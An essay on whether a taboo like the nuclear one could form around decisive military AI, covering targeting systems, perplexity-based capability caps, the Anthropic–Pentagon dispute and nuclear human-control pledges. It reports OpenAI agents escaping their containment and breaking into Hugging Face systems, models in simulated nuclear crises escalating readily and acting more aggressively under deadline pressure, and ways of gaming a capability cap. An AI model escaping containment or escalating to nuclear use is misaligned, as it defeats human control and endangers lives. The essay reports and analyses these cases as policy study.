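Schelling's line between nuclear and other weapons works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else, whereas AI has no equally recognizable first use. A government might use AI to read a rival's military messages, then to map the networks that control the rival's missiles, and then to plant code that could shut them down. Each step looks much like ordinary spying, but by the end the government could be able to disable the rival's deterrent with one command, without the rival knowing it was vulnerable. AI could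 also gradually strengthen the surveillance, propaganda and economic pressure that governments already use.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how hard it can be to determine what role AI played. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, although several people may have been checking targets at the same time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

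Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike.

People horrified by the strike that killed the children can reasonably blame the AI, the old intelligence or the officers who approved the target. If the weapon had been nuclear, nobody would have needed an investigation to identify it. It is hard for a taboo on a technology to develop from an event in which its role is so unclear.

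Researchers have looked for firmer limits. Hatz describes some proposals to restrict a few well-defined military capabilities and others to control advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. One of the works reviewed, by Mauricio Baker, argues that verifying an AI agreement might be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips also do much less to stop others from using a trained model once somebody releases it.

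### A limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI should keep people in control, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each of these "evolving limits". Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, commented in a post with the same title that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

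Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward earlier that month. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

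Jared Kaplan replied to Altman and Brockman for Anthropic four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore obey the limit and put its effort into that stage instead.

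*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives some evidence of how much this would matter, based on models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall (likely range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, two years of progress under a cap would roughly equal one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over exactly. Under a real cap, companies would have more reason to improve their models in other ways, so the slowdown could be smaller.

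Even if AI capability could be measured perfectly, a limit on it would differ from the nuclear taboo. The taboo was against using the bomb, and did not stop the United States from building more than 25,000 warheads. A capability limit would restrict building, as an arms control treaty does, and could be useful even without moral force. But it has the weakness that Schelling saw in a rule on nuclear weapons that allowed "only small ones". If everyone expects the limit to move, no particular number is an obvious place to stop.

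### Companies and governments

A norm also needs people who will keep to it under pressure. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude but kept contract terms against "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

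The war with Iran began two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. During those weeks, the Pentagon was reportedly using Claude in the war.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

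The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier with moral objections might withdraw the military's tools in the middle of a war. When Truman kept the bombs away from the generals, he gave them to a civilian agency that answered to him. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on a new technology. No treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, so a similar rule would have done little to restrain Eisenhower.

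Whoever wins in court, the case shows that one company can do little alone, because the government can punish it for refusing and buy from a competitor. A norm among AI companies would require most of the leading ones to refuse the same things, and they would probably need a law to protect them when they did.

Governments have come closer to a common rule on AI in nuclear launch decisions than on any other use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements in favour of human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration renewed the American pledge in May 2026.

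Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France also promise human involvement in actions critical to "informing" that decision, which should include the advice a president gets. A policy statement that Congress passed for 2025 mentions only carrying out the decision. Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

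The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also found that countries lack a shared understanding of the terms. The pledges are still worth having, but leaders sacrifice little by making them, because few want to give up the decision to launch. The pledges also do not limit the other ways a country uses AI against its rivals.

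### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A president who keeps the final decision might still ask an AI model for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google handled nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

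Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced what they would do, and then acted simultaneously. Their actions could differ from their announcements. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

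At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 percent of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
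|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 to all-out war from slightly lower levels of escalation. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

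GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches. This weakens the hope that developers could build restraint into AI itself, because a model that looks cautious in a low-pressure test may not stay cautious when it is about to lose.

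Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did little to restrain the models. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons in purely practical terms. GPT-5.2 never expressed horror, but it tried to limit its attacks to military targets and avoid cities. This restraint resembles the rule against killing civilians more than a taboo on the weapon. Many Americans in the surveys seemed to reason similarly.

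There are good reasons to doubt that these percentages predict the advice models would give in a real crisis. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but there were no real cities to lose. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Advising a president is also a different task from winning a game, and a president could ask the model for the case against using the bomb.

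The Cold War setting may have encouraged the models to imitate the strategists of that time, many of whom wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne replies that the setting cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently in it. The setting cannot explain those differences, but it may still explain the high rate of nuclear use the models had in common. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened.

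The experiment had no human players for comparison. The officials in Pauly's war games were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the models were, but they played under different rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. So models may well be less reluctant than people to use nuclear weapons, though the size of the difference is uncertain. For now, it would be unwise to assume that the taboo restrains an AI adviser just because its training data describes it.

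### How a norm might form anyway

The nuclear taboo also looked unlikely at first. It took years to form and survived attempts by Eisenhower and Dulles to destroy it. People had to draw and defend its line too, so the lack of an obvious line for AI today does not rule out a similar norm.

Some of the companies building AI are also asking for limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks no company can responsibly keep developing AI at full speed for much longer, because none has learned to control and monitor it well enough. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development in response. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

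This is a better start than the nuclear norm had with the American government, but it is harder to interpret. Tannenwald could cite American officials' resistance to the taboo as evidence that it did not merely serve American interests. AI companies, by contrast, may sincerely fear what they are building and also hope that rules will hold back their competitors. Their support will be more convincing once a limit has made one of them give up something substantial.

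Narrow norms seem more likely to succeed than a general norm against "decisive AI", because few people would apply that term to their own projects. Human control of nuclear launch decisions is already close to being a narrow norm. Another might forbid using AI to disable a rival's nuclear forces. That would rule out the most dangerous step towards a decisive advantage, and every nuclear power has a reason to want it. But other countries might not detect a violation until it was too late, so the norm would depend heavily on engineers and officers willing to refuse or to speak out.

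Such a norm would also need time. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. That effort failed, but the taboo kept growing. It had time to do so partly because the early bombs probably could not have won a war against the Soviet Union. Decisive AI would not have that weakness, so a norm against using it would have to be in place before anyone had it.
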